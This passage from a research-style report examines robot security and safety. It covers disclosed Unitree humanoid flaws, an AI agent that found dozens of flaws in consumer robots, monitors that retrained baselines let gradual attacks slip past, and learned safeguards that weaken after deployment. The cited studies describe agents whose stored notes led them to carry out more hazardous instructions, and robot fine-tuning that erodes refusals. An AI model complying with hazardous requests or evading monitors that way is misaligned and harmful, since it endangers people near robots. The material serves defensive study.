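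It is less clear whether owners have that firmware. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). On 2 September, Хакер reported that Unitree had prepared most of the repairs but had not said whether public firmware contained them (*Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права*, 2026). Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported the release of version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but added that Laflamme had not checked it himself. HOL's (2026) public record, compiled from official sources and last changed on 8 September, lists no fixed version. An owner who installs 1.5.5.0 is probably safer, but none of these accounts includes an independent test. No one has confirmed whether the flaws affect other Unitree models.

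The claim that one hacked G1 could infect the next attracted the most attention. According to Хакер, Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread on only two, in the same room. The test showed that one G1 could compromise another, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen in a warehouse with dozens of them. The cloud fix has since broken the exact sequence he demonstrated.

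### Unitree's response in 2025

Researchers described Unitree as much less responsive a year earlier. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre told IEEE Spectrum that they first contacted the company in May 2025 about UniPwn, a Bluetooth flaw in two of its robot dogs and two of its humanoids. They made little progress, and Unitree stopped replying in July. They published the flaw on 20 September, while the robots were still vulnerable. It received a CVE identifier six days later, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025). On 29 September, Unitree promised in a statement to send out the fixes "in the near future".

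In November 2025 Unitree opened a formal disclosure programme. Laflamme believes it was trying to rebuild trust after UniPwn. He praises its prompt replies but considers its security team too small. The timing fits the argument that publishing flaws puts pressure on makers, but does not prove it, because Unitree was also preparing to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange and had other reasons to protect its reputation.

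In February 2026, AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) disclosed another of Makris's findings, a weakness in how Unitree protects its firmware updates, together with a software tool that exploits it. AHA!, a group that publishes security flaws, made no attempt to tell Unitree first, "given past hostility". Unitree's disclosure programme had been open for three months by then, and Laflamme was getting quick answers from it, but the company's earlier silence had left enough distrust that it received no private warning about a flaw that appears to affect all its current robots.

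### An AI tool and three consumer robots

In March 2026, Mayoral-Vilches, Laflamme and colleagues reported tests of CAI (Cybersecurity AI), Alias Robotics' AI hacking agent. They gave the agent only the name of each product.

| Robot | Flaws found | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | Send commands to any of 267 connected mowers |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton | 12 | Interfere with the motors on someone's legs |
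| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | Turn off the suction that holds it to the glass |

The 38 flaws took about seven hours of analysis. The team estimates that experts would have needed 33 hours, but notes that its times are approximate and were not measured under controlled conditions. In the paper's summary, the team also claims that the work would once have taken "months of specialized security research", which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours. An outside team examined the exoskeleton without CAI and got similar results in about five hours.

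The more important claim is that anyone with such a tool can now hack a robot without specialist knowledge. The study didn't test this, because human operators guided CAI throughout and stepped in when its tests reached the makers' cloud services. Giving the tool to people with no security training would be a better test.

The total of 38 flaws also needs some caution. Two of the exoskeleton flaws were inferred from the code without a working demonstration, and one of the window cleaner's appeared only once. The team rated the severity of the flaws itself, and several of its members work for Alias Robotics. Still, the worst flaws were basic, such as missing logins and a password shared by a whole fleet, so it is believable that a machine can find them quickly.

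### Evidence from other software

Modern Robotics & A.I. describes tests that the AI company Anthropic presented on 2 December 2026. Its Claude models found 11 of 21 known flaws when given the code with no hints. They also found new ones, including a serious flaw in macOS and more than a hundred in one part of the Linux kernel. The tests did not concern robots, but many robots run Linux, including the Hookii mower, so some of these flaws may exist in robots too. Whether an attacker could use them depends on the robot's version and settings.

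Work on firmware is closer to robotics. Finite State (2026), a product-security company, announced results from 35 firmware images for routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and similar devices. Its AI system flagged 802 possible flaws that could let an attacker run commands or code remotely. The researchers demonstrated 68 of them, or 8.5%. The rest may be false alarms or real flaws that are hard to prove. These results come from a press release for a conference talk, so the methods still need outside review.

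Searches that are cheap to run leave defenders with far more checking to do than attackers. If checking each flag takes two hours, a defender who wants to find all 68 real flaws has to spend about 1,600 hours. An attacker needs only one real flaw and, checking the flags in random order, would find it after about 12 attempts on average, or 23 hours.

### Whether cheaper searches favour attackers

Suppose a maker starts looking for flaws on the day a robot goes on sale. It finds a particular flaw after D weeks and needs R weeks to repair it and update the fleet. An attacker finds the same flaw after A weeks. The fix arrives in time if

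D + R < A

Suppose a robot maker needs 10 weeks to find a flaw and 15 more to repair and update its fleet, while an attacker needs 30 weeks to find the same flaw. The fix arrives in week 25, five weeks before the attacker finds the flaw. If AI makes both searches five times as fast, the maker finds the flaw after two weeks and the attacker after six. Repairs still take 15 weeks, so the fix arrives in week 17 and the fleet is exposed for 11 weeks. To stay ahead, the maker would have to repair and update the whole fleet in under four weeks. An equal speedup in searching can therefore help attackers more than defenders, because it doesn't speed up repairs.

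But a maker can search for flaws before the robot goes on sale, which an attacker usually can't. A flaw found at that stage can be fixed without an update. Seven hours of analysis is very little time in the development of three products, and it would probably have exposed the missing logins in all three robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested. If makers search their new robots for flaws, making those searches easier could favour them over attackers.

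Some makers refuse reports of flaws from outside researchers. Hypershell told the team that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". Others accept reports but are slow to fix the flaws. Unitree added the cloud check within about two months of Laflamme's report, which Paganini regards as a good response, but that is twice the four weeks available in the example. Firmware fixes take longer because they have to reach each robot separately. Only about half of the known robot flaws have a confirmed fix.

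Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose to speed up repairs with AI agents that write, test and install fixes on the robot by themselves, but they did not build or test such an agent. An agent that could rewrite a robot's software would be an attractive target, and a hasty repair to a motor controller could cause an accident. For now, the argument that cheaper searches for flaws favour attackers is convincing for robots already in use whose makers fix flaws slowly or not at all.

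### How much to publish, and when

| Approach | Example | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | AHA! released a tool along with its report | Anyone can check the claim and look for similar flaws | Attackers get a working method, perhaps before a fix exists |
| Delayed detail | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues withheld exploit details until fixes were ready | Owners get a warning and the maker gets time | Attackers may work out the missing details |
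| Restricted sharing | Laflamme first gave his Go2 report only to Unitree | Few people learn how to exploit the flaw | The report can leak, and most owners know nothing |

Restricted sharing failed quickly in the Go2 case. Laflamme sent Unitree a private link, and about a week later a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X. The researcher removed the post the next day, and Laflamme thinks posting it was an honest mistake. Warning selected owners in private can also fail. Makris says he tried to contact the British police force that had the Go2 before he made UniPwn public, but it ignored him.

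AI may also make it less useful to delay publishing the details of a flaw. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite work in which language models rebuilt working exploits for published flaws at an average cost of $2.77 each. That work isn't specific to robots, and we can't tell from an average cost how often the attempts failed. Attackers may also need a humanoid robot, which costs about $20,000, to test an exploit for one. But if attackers can often fill in the missing details cheaply, withholding them gives a maker only days or weeks of extra time, instead of the months it once did.

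The same team chose not to request CVE identifiers, arguing that they do little to get products repaired. It notes that in 2024 the US vulnerability database left 93.4% of new entries unanalysed for months. The UniBLEed record lends the argument some support, since it listed no fixed version a week after the reported release. Even so, an identifier makes it much easier for an owner to look up a flaw and ask the maker about it.

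When a maker is cooperating, the best default is to withhold technical details until a firm deadline. By that standard, Laflamme published UniBLEed slightly too early. The cloud fix had closed the easier route, but the firmware update reportedly came out five days after his article, and owners then needed time to install it. Waiting a few more weeks would have done them little harm. If a maker doesn't respond, researchers can first publish a warning and protective steps, then release the details after a short, fixed period. If a maker refuses all reports, as Hypershell did, waiting longer to publish gives owners no extra protection.

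## What degradation means, and how wear reduces safety margins

A robot that leaves the factory with no known flaws can still become less safe in service. Degradation is a change for the worse in a stated safety property over time. The property has to be specific enough to test, such as "from 1.5 m/s on a dry, level floor, the robot stops within 0.5 m". The safety margin is then the distance left before the limit:

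margin(t) = limit − value measured at time t

The property degrades while the margin shrinks, and it fails when the margin drops below zero.

### Changes that are easy to confuse

| What the operator learns | What has changed | Is it degradation? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops a few millimetres later each month | A safety property, gradually | Yes |
| Deliveries take longer than last year | Task performance | Only if a safety property has also worsened |
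| A brake cable has snapped | A safety property, in an instant | No, it is a sudden fault, although wear may have caused it |
| Every unit has always shared one encryption key | Only what people know about the robot | No, it is an old flaw |

A robot's performance and safety can change independently. *Robot Vitals and Robot Health* (2022) describes a score that tracks how well a robot is performing during a task, and the score falls as tasks take longer. Worn brakes might not affect such a score, because a robot can deliver boxes just as quickly with them until it has to stop for a person.

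An old flaw can still lead to degradation, depending on which security property is considered. "Each robot has its own key" was false for the Go2 from the start, so this property did not degrade. But "nobody can take over the robot with public tools" may be true until someone publishes a tool that exploits the flaw.

Degradation comes from physical wear, changes in learned behaviour, and changes in what attackers know or in the maker's software support. All three weaken the case for testing a robot once and then trusting it. Ma and colleagues consider one-time validation insufficient because an action's safety depends on the physical state. Wear changes that state even if the robot repeats the same task in the same room.

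### A brake that loses a third of its force

A robot that travels at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration a stops after a distance of

d = v² / 2a

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s with a deceleration of 3 m/s² stops in 2.25/6 = 0.375 m. If wear reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², it needs 2.25/4, or about 0.563 m. If the stopping limit is 0.5 m, the margin falls from 12.5 cm to minus 6.3 cm. The worn robot, braking from half a metre away, would still be moving at 0.5 m/s when it reached a person. These distances leave out reaction time, during which the robot continues at full speed.

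The software has not changed since the first day. Its signature still verifies, and the controller still sends the right braking command at the right moment. The operator could bring the robot back within the limit by lowering its top speed by only 6%, to 1.41 m/s, but would first have to know that the brakes had worn.

Rules for factory presses already address brake wear. *Brakes*, a safety order from the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires a press's brake monitor to block the next stroke if the stopping time or braking distance becomes too long for the press's safety distance. A mobile robot could similarly measure its stopping distance at every routine stop and lower its speed limit as that distance grew.

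### How often to test a safety device

Some protections give no sign that they have failed until someone needs them. An emergency brake that engages only when the main controller crashes may go unused for years. Let λ be the rate at which such a device develops dangerous failures that nobody notices, and T the time between tests. If each test finds every failure and the repair is complete, the chance that the device has failed rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. The average is

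λT / 2

With λ = 0.000001 failures per hour, yearly testing (8,760 hours) gives an average failure probability of about 0.0044, and monthly testing (730 hours) about 0.00037. The brake would fail to work in about one emergency in 230 with yearly tests and one in 2,700 with monthly tests. According to J. J. Keller's compliance guide *Mechanical power presses*, US employers must test the clutch and brake even more often, at least weekly, on presses without control reliability and brake monitoring.

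The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so it underestimates the risk for parts that fail more often as they age. It also assumes that the brake's failure is independent of the emergency. That is reasonable when a child runs in front of the robot, but an attacker can disable the brake and then drive the robot at someone. The chance that the brake won't work in that emergency is close to 1, however recently a technician tested it.

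Suppose accidents create one emergency a year, and the chance of an attacker disabling the brake and then causing an emergency is 1% a year. The expected number of emergencies without a brake is then 0.0044 + 0.01 = 0.0144 a year with yearly tests and 0.0104 with monthly tests. Monthly testing removes 92% of the risk from accidents but only 28% of the total. More frequent tests would achieve little, so the operator should instead look for a brake that the robot's software cannot disable. Testing helps against an attacker mainly when the attacker disables the brake long before causing the emergency.

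### What ageing does to joints and sensors

*Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) reports a test in which two plastic actuators ran through the movements of a walking robot for 57 hours, the equivalent of about 420,000 strides. Neither actuator failed. Their efficiency fell by 3.5% in the first 8–10 hours and later recovered almost completely. But backlash, the free play in the gears when a joint changes direction, grew by about 13 milliradians per actuator, and efficiency measurements alone would have missed this wear. At the end of a 30 cm leg, that increase adds about 4 mm of movement that the motor does not control.

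*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek et al., 2026) simulated how such changes affect an arm controlled by the VLA π0.5. The model received no warning that the arm had changed.

| Simulated condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Normal arm | 97.0% |
| Worn gears and bearings in the elbow only | 55.6% |
| Friction rising with temperature during the task | 54.1% |
| Worn gears in every joint | 33.2% |
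| Worn gears and bearings in every joint | 29.5% |

Their physical tests, which compared a new arm with one that had been in use for a year, showed a much smaller effect. The mismatch between commanded and actual movement averaged 32.9% on the new arm and 35.0% on the older one, and π0.5 completed 43% of its tasks on both.

This comparison could easily understate ageing. Lee and colleagues trained the model separately on demonstrations from each arm, so it may already have learned to work with the older arm's wear. They tested only one arm of each age, so nobody can separate the effect of use from ordinary differences between arms. With 100 attempts per arm, the test could also miss a difference of ten percentage points. The simulated results depend on how severe the researchers made the wear. The two sets of results show that a worn arm can cause a VLA to fail, but not that a typical arm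 will do so after a year.

Lee and colleagues also propose having the model continually adjust its commands to compensate for the mismatch. This raised the success rate to 76% on the new arm and 74% on the older one. They caution that better task performance does not guarantee safety. Compensating for wear also makes it harder to detect from task performance alone, so a robot's joints may be close to failure by the time its performance drops.

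Lee and colleagues note that the friction in a joint varies with both temperature and wear. A change in temperature between two checks can therefore look like wear or hide it.

Sensors and batteries age too. Feng and colleagues include calibration drift, thermal stress and component wear among the non-malicious causes of false readings. If a camera's mount shifts by one degree, an object 3 m away appears about 5 cm to one side, which is enough for a gripper to knock over a glass. A drone that can fly for 20 minutes and keeps 20% of its charge for landing has a four-minute reserve. If the battery loses a quarter of its capacity and the drone still keeps 20%, the reserve drops to three minutes.

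### Attacks that accelerate wear

An attacker could also cause wear deliberately. Feng and colleagues warn that repeated aggressive movement may add mechanical and thermal stress, and that the damage depends on the actuator and its protection. In standard bearing calculations, the expected life of a ball bearing falls with the cube of its load, so a 25% increase in load cuts its life roughly in half.

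Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges in a real-world attack. Although it did not involve robots, it shows that attackers can use control software to wear out machinery and conceal the damage.

The laboratory evidence is weaker. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) describes recorded attacks on a small water-treatment plant built for research. Some used false water levels that could empty a tank and damage a pump, but the pump damage was expected rather than measured. In an experiment listed in NIST's *Data Sets*, researchers deliberately damaged the rail of a moving machine and could infer the effect from an inertial sensor or a laser reference. The experiment supports the case for monitoring but involved no attacker.

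*Wear-Clearance-Impact Coupling in the Jansen Linkage* (2026), a simulation study, predicts that the gap in a worn joint of a walking leg roughly doubles the peak contact forces. Harder impacts would widen the gap further, so a short attack could start damage that continues during normal use. The study does not model an attack, and its predictions still need physical tests.

Taken together, this evidence makes accelerated wear a plausible threat to robots, but none of it documents a robot that an attacker wore out.

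Such an attack would be hard to investigate because the damage can appear after the attacker has left. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) therefore defines the period when an attack operates separately from the period when it affects the system. For example, someone could overload a joint for a week in March, and the joint could fail in June. A recorder that saves only the minutes before an alarm would capture the failure but not the overload that caused it. Daily totals of each joint's load, temperature and changes of direction need little storage, and a copy kept away from the robot could reveal the overload.

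### What a monitor should treat as normal

As a robot's parts wear, its behaviour moves further from its original baseline, so a monitor that uses a fixed baseline raises more and more false alarms. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of the water-treatment plant in which ordinary drift made a detector trained on older data useless. Engineers often retrain detectors on recent data to correct for this, but in simulated attacks based on the plant's data, retrained detectors came to classify gradually falsified readings as normal. Stricter alarm thresholds made these attacks harder, but thresholds that are too strict bring back the false alarms.

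The office robot's worn wheels, which shift its average residual by 5 mm, show the size of the trade-off. Suppose that this wear takes 250 days, or 0.02 mm a day, and that a monitor raises an alarm when the average is 5 mm from normal. Leaving noise aside, compare three versions in a fleet of 1,000 robots:

- A fixed monitor keeps the value from the factory as its normal.
- A relearning monitor moves its normal value a tenth of the way towards the latest average every day.
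- A limited monitor relearns in the same way, but also raises an alarm when its normal value has moved 10 mm from the factory value.

| Monitor | Alarms a year from ordinary wear | Largest shift that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | About 1,460 | 5 mm |
| Relearning | None | About 18 cm after a year, and still growing |
| Limited | About 720 | 15 mm |

The alarm counts assume that a mechanic replaces the wheels after each alarm. The relearning monitor's normal value lags a steady drift by ten days of change. Under ordinary wear, this lag is only 0.2 mm, but any steady drift below 0.5 mm a day also stays under the alarm threshold. The limited monitor raises half as many alarms as the fixed monitor and still limits how much shift can go undetected, which makes it the best of the three for most fleets.

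A monitor that keeps learning cannot distinguish wear from an attack that moves at the same pace, no matter how fast the monitor learns. An attacker can also introduce false changes while genuine ones are under way, according to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). A fixed monitor treats an attack as normal if the attack was already active when engineers recorded the baseline. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have studied corrupted training data in industrial detectors far less than attacks on detectors that are already trained, and that the work on corrupted data has concentrated on detectors that keep learning.

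In *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) tested a fixed baseline on 21 car-factory robots with up to three years of data. Their monitor measures the gap between commanded and measured torque in a joint, groups each reading with the two before it, and records which combinations occur while the robot is healthy. Its health score is the share of the latest 5,000 readings, about 17 minutes of data, that fall outside those combinations. This avoids a common source of false alarms, because the baseline already includes the robot's abrupt switches between waiting, moving and holding a load. However, a new task could look like damage until someone records a new baseline.

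Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues report that their monitor outperformed standard deep-learning monitors. However, only five of the robots had confirmed mechanical failures, so even a monitor that caught all five could have a true detection rate as low as 55%. The test concerned wear, so it provides little evidence about detecting attacks.

### Fixed references, calibration and inspection

A better reference is one that neither ageing nor an attacker can easily change. *Industrial Robot Accuracy Degradation Monitoring and Quick Health Assessment*, by Qiao and Weiss, describes a check based on such a reference, which they developed at NIST, the US standards institute. The robot makes a series of programmed moves, and engineers compare the position and angle of its tool with the nominal values. According to a 2019 NIST flyer, the check takes as little as ten minutes. At that rate, checking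 1,000 robots monthly would take about 2,000 hours a year.

A robot's position accuracy should be measured by an instrument outside the robot, because a worn or falsified joint sensor can make the robot report the expected position when its tool is somewhere else. NIST's *Degradation Measurement of Robot Arm Position Accuracy*, a dataset on a small industrial arm, includes tool positions recorded by a separate measuring system at different temperatures, loads and speeds. Repeating a check under the same conditions would help engineers avoid mistaking the effects of heat for wear.

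Scheduled calibration can reveal a slow change, but a technician who resets the robot to zero without recording the error erases the evidence, as a monitor does when it automatically relearns its baseline. Technicians should therefore record the error before correcting it and compare it with earlier visits and with similar robots. If 999 robots drift by 2 mm between visits and one drifts by 12 mm, that one needs an investigation even if it is still within its limits. Comparing robots will not reveal an attack that affects the whole fleet equally, so the original factory values are also worth keeping.

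Independent inspection adds people and instruments that an attacker who has compromised the robot does not control. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a brake test for mining vehicles when an inspector has reasonable cause to doubt the brakes, unless the operator takes the vehicle out of service for repair. The inspector compares the result with a fixed table rather than with the vehicle's own baseline. At 10 mph, for example, a vehicle of up to 36,000 pounds must stop within 34 feet.

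Inspecting robots only when there is reasonable cause would be a mistake, because a slow attack may give an inspector no reason to suspect a problem. Random inspections would be harder for an attacker to prepare for than scheduled ones or those that follow a complaint. An inspector with a tape measure could find that the office robot needs 0.563 m to stop without knowing whether wear or an attacker had lengthened the distance. Either way, the robot should slow down or leave service until someone repairs its brakes.

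## How learned safeguards weaken after deployment

A learned safeguard, such as a model's tendency to refuse when a child asks for a knife, can weaken while every motor and sensor works as new. Unlike a worn brake, which a mechanic can measure and replace, the safeguard has no part to inspect, so the operator can usually discover the change only by testing the behaviour again.

### Four routes

| Route | What changes | Example in the office robot |
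|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | The maker trains it on new deliveries, and it becomes less cautious near people |
| Stored experience | The notes that the model consults | Notes from hundreds of successful deliveries encourage it to go ahead with a dangerous one |
| A long task | The working context, meaning the text and images the model is currently handling | By the afternoon, a summary of the day's work no longer includes the morning's order to stay out of the laboratory |
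| A changed environment | The surroundings or the robot's body | A speed that was safe on carpet is too fast on a newly polished floor |

Comparing the deployed weights with those that passed testing would reveal only the first of these four changes. Unlike backdoors, these changes can occur without an attacker, but attackers can benefit from all of them because a harmful request that once failed may succeed months later.

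### A household agent that learned from harmless tasks

The fullest evidence on stored experience in a household setting comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They used seven language models, one at a time, to plan the actions of an agent in a simulated home. The agent worked through 269 harmless tasks and stored short notes on what it had learned from each. For a new task x, the system retrieved the three most relevant notes, M(x), and added them to the prompt:

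y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

Here y is the model's output and θ is its weights, which never changed. Every 20 steps, the researchers gave the agent a separate set of 269 hazardous instructions, and GPT-4o judged the results. They use "attack success rate" to mean the share of these instructions that the agent carried out, although each "attack" was only a request.

The rate rose early for all seven models, then levelled off, and none returned to its starting level. The paper lists start and end values for five of them:

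| Model | Before | Equally long prompt without notes | After the harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

The second column of figures is a control for prompt length. With extra instructions in place of the notes, the average rate was 22.7%, close to the 23.3% at the start and well below the 29.9% with notes. The increase therefore came from the content of the notes rather than the length of the prompt. In another version of the experiment, the researchers prepared all the notes in advance and left them fixed. The rate rose for all seven models, from an average of 22.5% to 30.2%.

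One example shows how harmless notes can do this. The agent's three stored notes contained advice to find and activate key components, locate objects and break tasks into steps, but nothing about when to stop. When told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited all three notes and planned to do it.

Some of the increase came from the agent becoming more competent rather than less cautious. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which the notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly fixed the format of a plan that would otherwise have failed. The robot becomes more dangerous either way, but stronger refusals would be the wrong fix for a model that had never refused. The prompt in the published examples tells the agent to try even if objects are missing and doesn't mention danger, so a more careful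 prompt might have given lower rates of unsafe responses throughout.

The increases for individual models are fairly small. GPT-4o went from 57 hazardous tasks to 75, and Qwen3-235B from 68 to 75, which could easily be chance. The agreement across models is more convincing than any single model's increase.

This result comes from an agent in a simulation rather than from months of observing a fleet of robots. A robot that makes 20 deliveries a day would finish 269 tasks in two weeks. Zhao and colleagues also report a run of more than 800 steps, but that agent used websites, not the simulated home. The success rate of attacks on it rose from about 52% to just over 55%. With 657 test cases, a difference of three points is only about one standard error, so this run is weak evidence that the decline continues.

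Studies of text agents provide indirect support. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent's attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6% after it built up a memory. In the same study's simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes an agent whose memory of routine configuration work led it to handle passwords and similar credentials carelessly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) finds that agents with frozen weights can deteriorate while their replies remain well formed, so an operator who reads only the replies may not notice.

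### Whether robot training removes refusals

The training that turns a vision-language model into a vision-language-action (VLA) model could weaken its ability to refuse harmful requests, or it could leave that ability intact but give the model no way to express a refusal.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) provides direct evidence of weakening. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a model's internal values, to separate harmful from harmless instructions. Across two model families, the probe worked almost perfectly on the original models and much less well after robot training, especially when an instruction only implied the harm. The vision-language-action models (VLAs) in the study output only movements and could not refuse, and neither of the two robot policies responded to the harm in a request. One policy failed to carry out many harmful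 requests, which made it seem safer, but it failed every request that included a reason, whether or not the request was harmful.

The form of the output can also suppress refusals without any change to the weights. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it answered questions about images, but only 9.7% when it had to give the location of an object. Robot commands are more like coordinates than conversation, so a drop in refusals after robot training doesn't prove that the model has forgotten what is harmful.

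Later training can teach a robot policy to hold back. *HazardArena* (2026) compares two VLAs trained only on safe tasks with versions that also saw examples of refusal:

| Model | Training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26% | 1% |
| π0 | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% |
| π0 | With refusals | 36% | 4% |

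Policies trained only on safe demonstrations completed unsafe tasks nearly as often as safe ones. Adding refusals to the training data removed most of the unsafe behaviour, with no measured drop in performance on safe tasks. These averages don't show how well the refusals would carry over to unfamiliar hazards.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains for physical safety instead of refusals. It estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can, and rewards recovery when the robot is near the point where it no longer can. The method reduced the accumulated safety cost by an average of 57% across five benchmarks.

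Later training might remove a safeguard that earlier training added. The evidence is mixed, and it concerns abilities other than refusing. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, observe that learning to produce actions often reduces a model's reasoning and understanding of images. They propose describing movements in ordinary language, so that developers need to change far less of the model. But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that models that are already VLAs keep their earlier skills well as they learn new tasks. The results are compatible, since the first conversion to robot control could do more damage than later training.

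Neither study shows what happens to safe behaviour. A policy could keep its ability to stack blocks but no longer stop when a hand comes near. No published experiment appears to have measured a robot policy's response to hazards both before and after training it on new harmless tasks.

### Harmless training data in text models

Text models have had that test. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples and then gave them harmful requests. They chose the examples in three ways, using the size of each example's gradient:

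G_i = ‖∇_θ L(x_i, y_i; θ₀)‖

This measures how strongly example i would push the model's weights away from their starting values, θ₀. L is the training loss, which is large when the model's answer differs greatly from the one in the example.

| Model | Attack success before | Random examples | Largest gradients | Gradients near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 12.7% | 18.4% | 5.8% |
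| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 9.8% | 15.1% | 4.9% |

Training on harmless data made both models less safe, and carefully selecting the training examples prevented most of the damage. The examples with the largest gradients were often questions with very short answers, which conflict with a chat model's wordy style. In a test with four training tasks in a row, the attack success rate was 16.6% without selection and 6.0% with it. Training on a random sample gave 11.8%, so part of the benefit may have come from using less data. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety more, but reduced task performance by 0.8–1.9 points.

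The method may not work for the first stage of robot training, when a chat model learns from demonstrations to output motor commands. These commands differ from its usual answers far more than a short answer does, so almost every example could have a large gradient. The method seems more promising for later updates to a finished VLA, where most new demonstrations resemble the old ones.

### Long tasks and the figure of 1,000 interactions

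A model can handle only a limited amount of text and images at once, so agents on long tasks often summarise their earlier work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, explains that a summary designed to keep what the task needs can omit a safety rule that hasn't yet come up. For example, a delivery robot's summary could omit an order to avoid the laboratory because the order doesn't matter until a delivery takes the robot past the laboratory door.

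Models can fail for reasons other than a full context. The survey describes a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had some runs that fell into a loop and rarely recovered, with no clear link to how full the context was. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that the content of a long context can also pull text agents away from their goals, and recommends long simulated tasks before deployment. A practical precaution is to keep safety rules outside the history, as RoboGuard does, and reinsert them before each decision.

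One of two published estimates of how soon agents drift, both from simulation, is about 1,000 interactions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites this figure from simulations by Lam and colleagues and treats it as an order-of-magnitude estimate, so the actual number could be anywhere from roughly 300 to 3,000. A robot with 20 interactions a day could therefore drift after anywhere from two weeks to five months, a range too wide for a maintenance schedule.

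Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, simulated office workflows such as financial analysis and scored agents on consistency, tool use and coordination. Neither the tasks nor the score concerned physical safety. The score fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions. That figure depends on the threshold, and the paper defines drift more strictly, as a score below 0.75 in three consecutive windows.

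### Whether to freeze a deployed model

A frozen model stops learning when it enters service. The argument for freezing is that engineers can test the model thoroughly, list its failures and expect the same behaviour afterwards. If a model instead changes itself every night, each day's test results are out of date by the next day.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that the world around a frozen model keeps changing. They list four causes: the system's own actions, outside changes such as weather and wear, new goals, and situations that never occurred in training. In their view, a frozen model either becomes unsafe or depends on people to notice and retrain it, which has its own risks.

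In one simulated experiment, a motor must swing a pendulum upright while the pendulum's joint rusts. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps, and the researchers saved a frozen copy every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learner when there was no rust, but with rust they could no longer produce enough force, while the learner adapted. The same trend appeared in 30 runs. The experiment clearly demonstrates how a frozen agent can fail as its hardware degrades, but it measures how well the agent balances a rod, and a mistake could not hurt anyone.

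Their commercial examples don't settle the safety question either. Cursor Tab, which suggests computer code, used new feedback to update its model every 1.5 to 2 hours, and users accepted 28% more of its suggestions. But a programmer can reject a bad suggestion before it does anything, while a person standing beside a robot arm often can't stop a bad movement before it happens.

Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems with a trustworthy feedback signal, and they acknowledge that a failing sensor could corrupt that signal. This restriction is severe for robots. Feedback that records only whether a box arrived would reward a robot for squeezing past people to deliver it. An attacker who can falsify the feedback can also influence what the robot learns, much as false readings can teach a relearning monitor to accept an attack as normal.

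| Change | Better response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual friction in a joint, measured by an outside instrument | Learning within fixed limits | The feedback is reliable and each correction is small |
| A new building or unfamiliar objects | Pause, retrain and test again | The old tests don't apply, and learning on the job means making mistakes near people |
| A rare but severe hazard | A frozen model with separate physical limits | The robot can't have enough accidents to learn from |
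| Feedback that outsiders can influence | A frozen model | Learning gives an attacker another way in |
| A new safety rule | A deliberate update | People already know what should change |

Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of adaptation, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They object mainly to people deciding when it happens. For robots that work near people, human control over updates is worth some lost performance. The household agent became less safe even though the kinds of task stayed the same, which is a strong reason for caution about learning after deployment. It also shows that a robot's stored notes, as well as its weights, have to stay fixed between tests if it is supposed to keep its tested behaviour.

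### Limits on memory, regression tests and rollback

The simplest way to limit an agent's memory is to retrieve fewer notes. Zhao and colleagues found that a household agent using Qwen3-14B carried out more hazardous instructions when it retrieved seven or nine notes per task than when it retrieved one or three.

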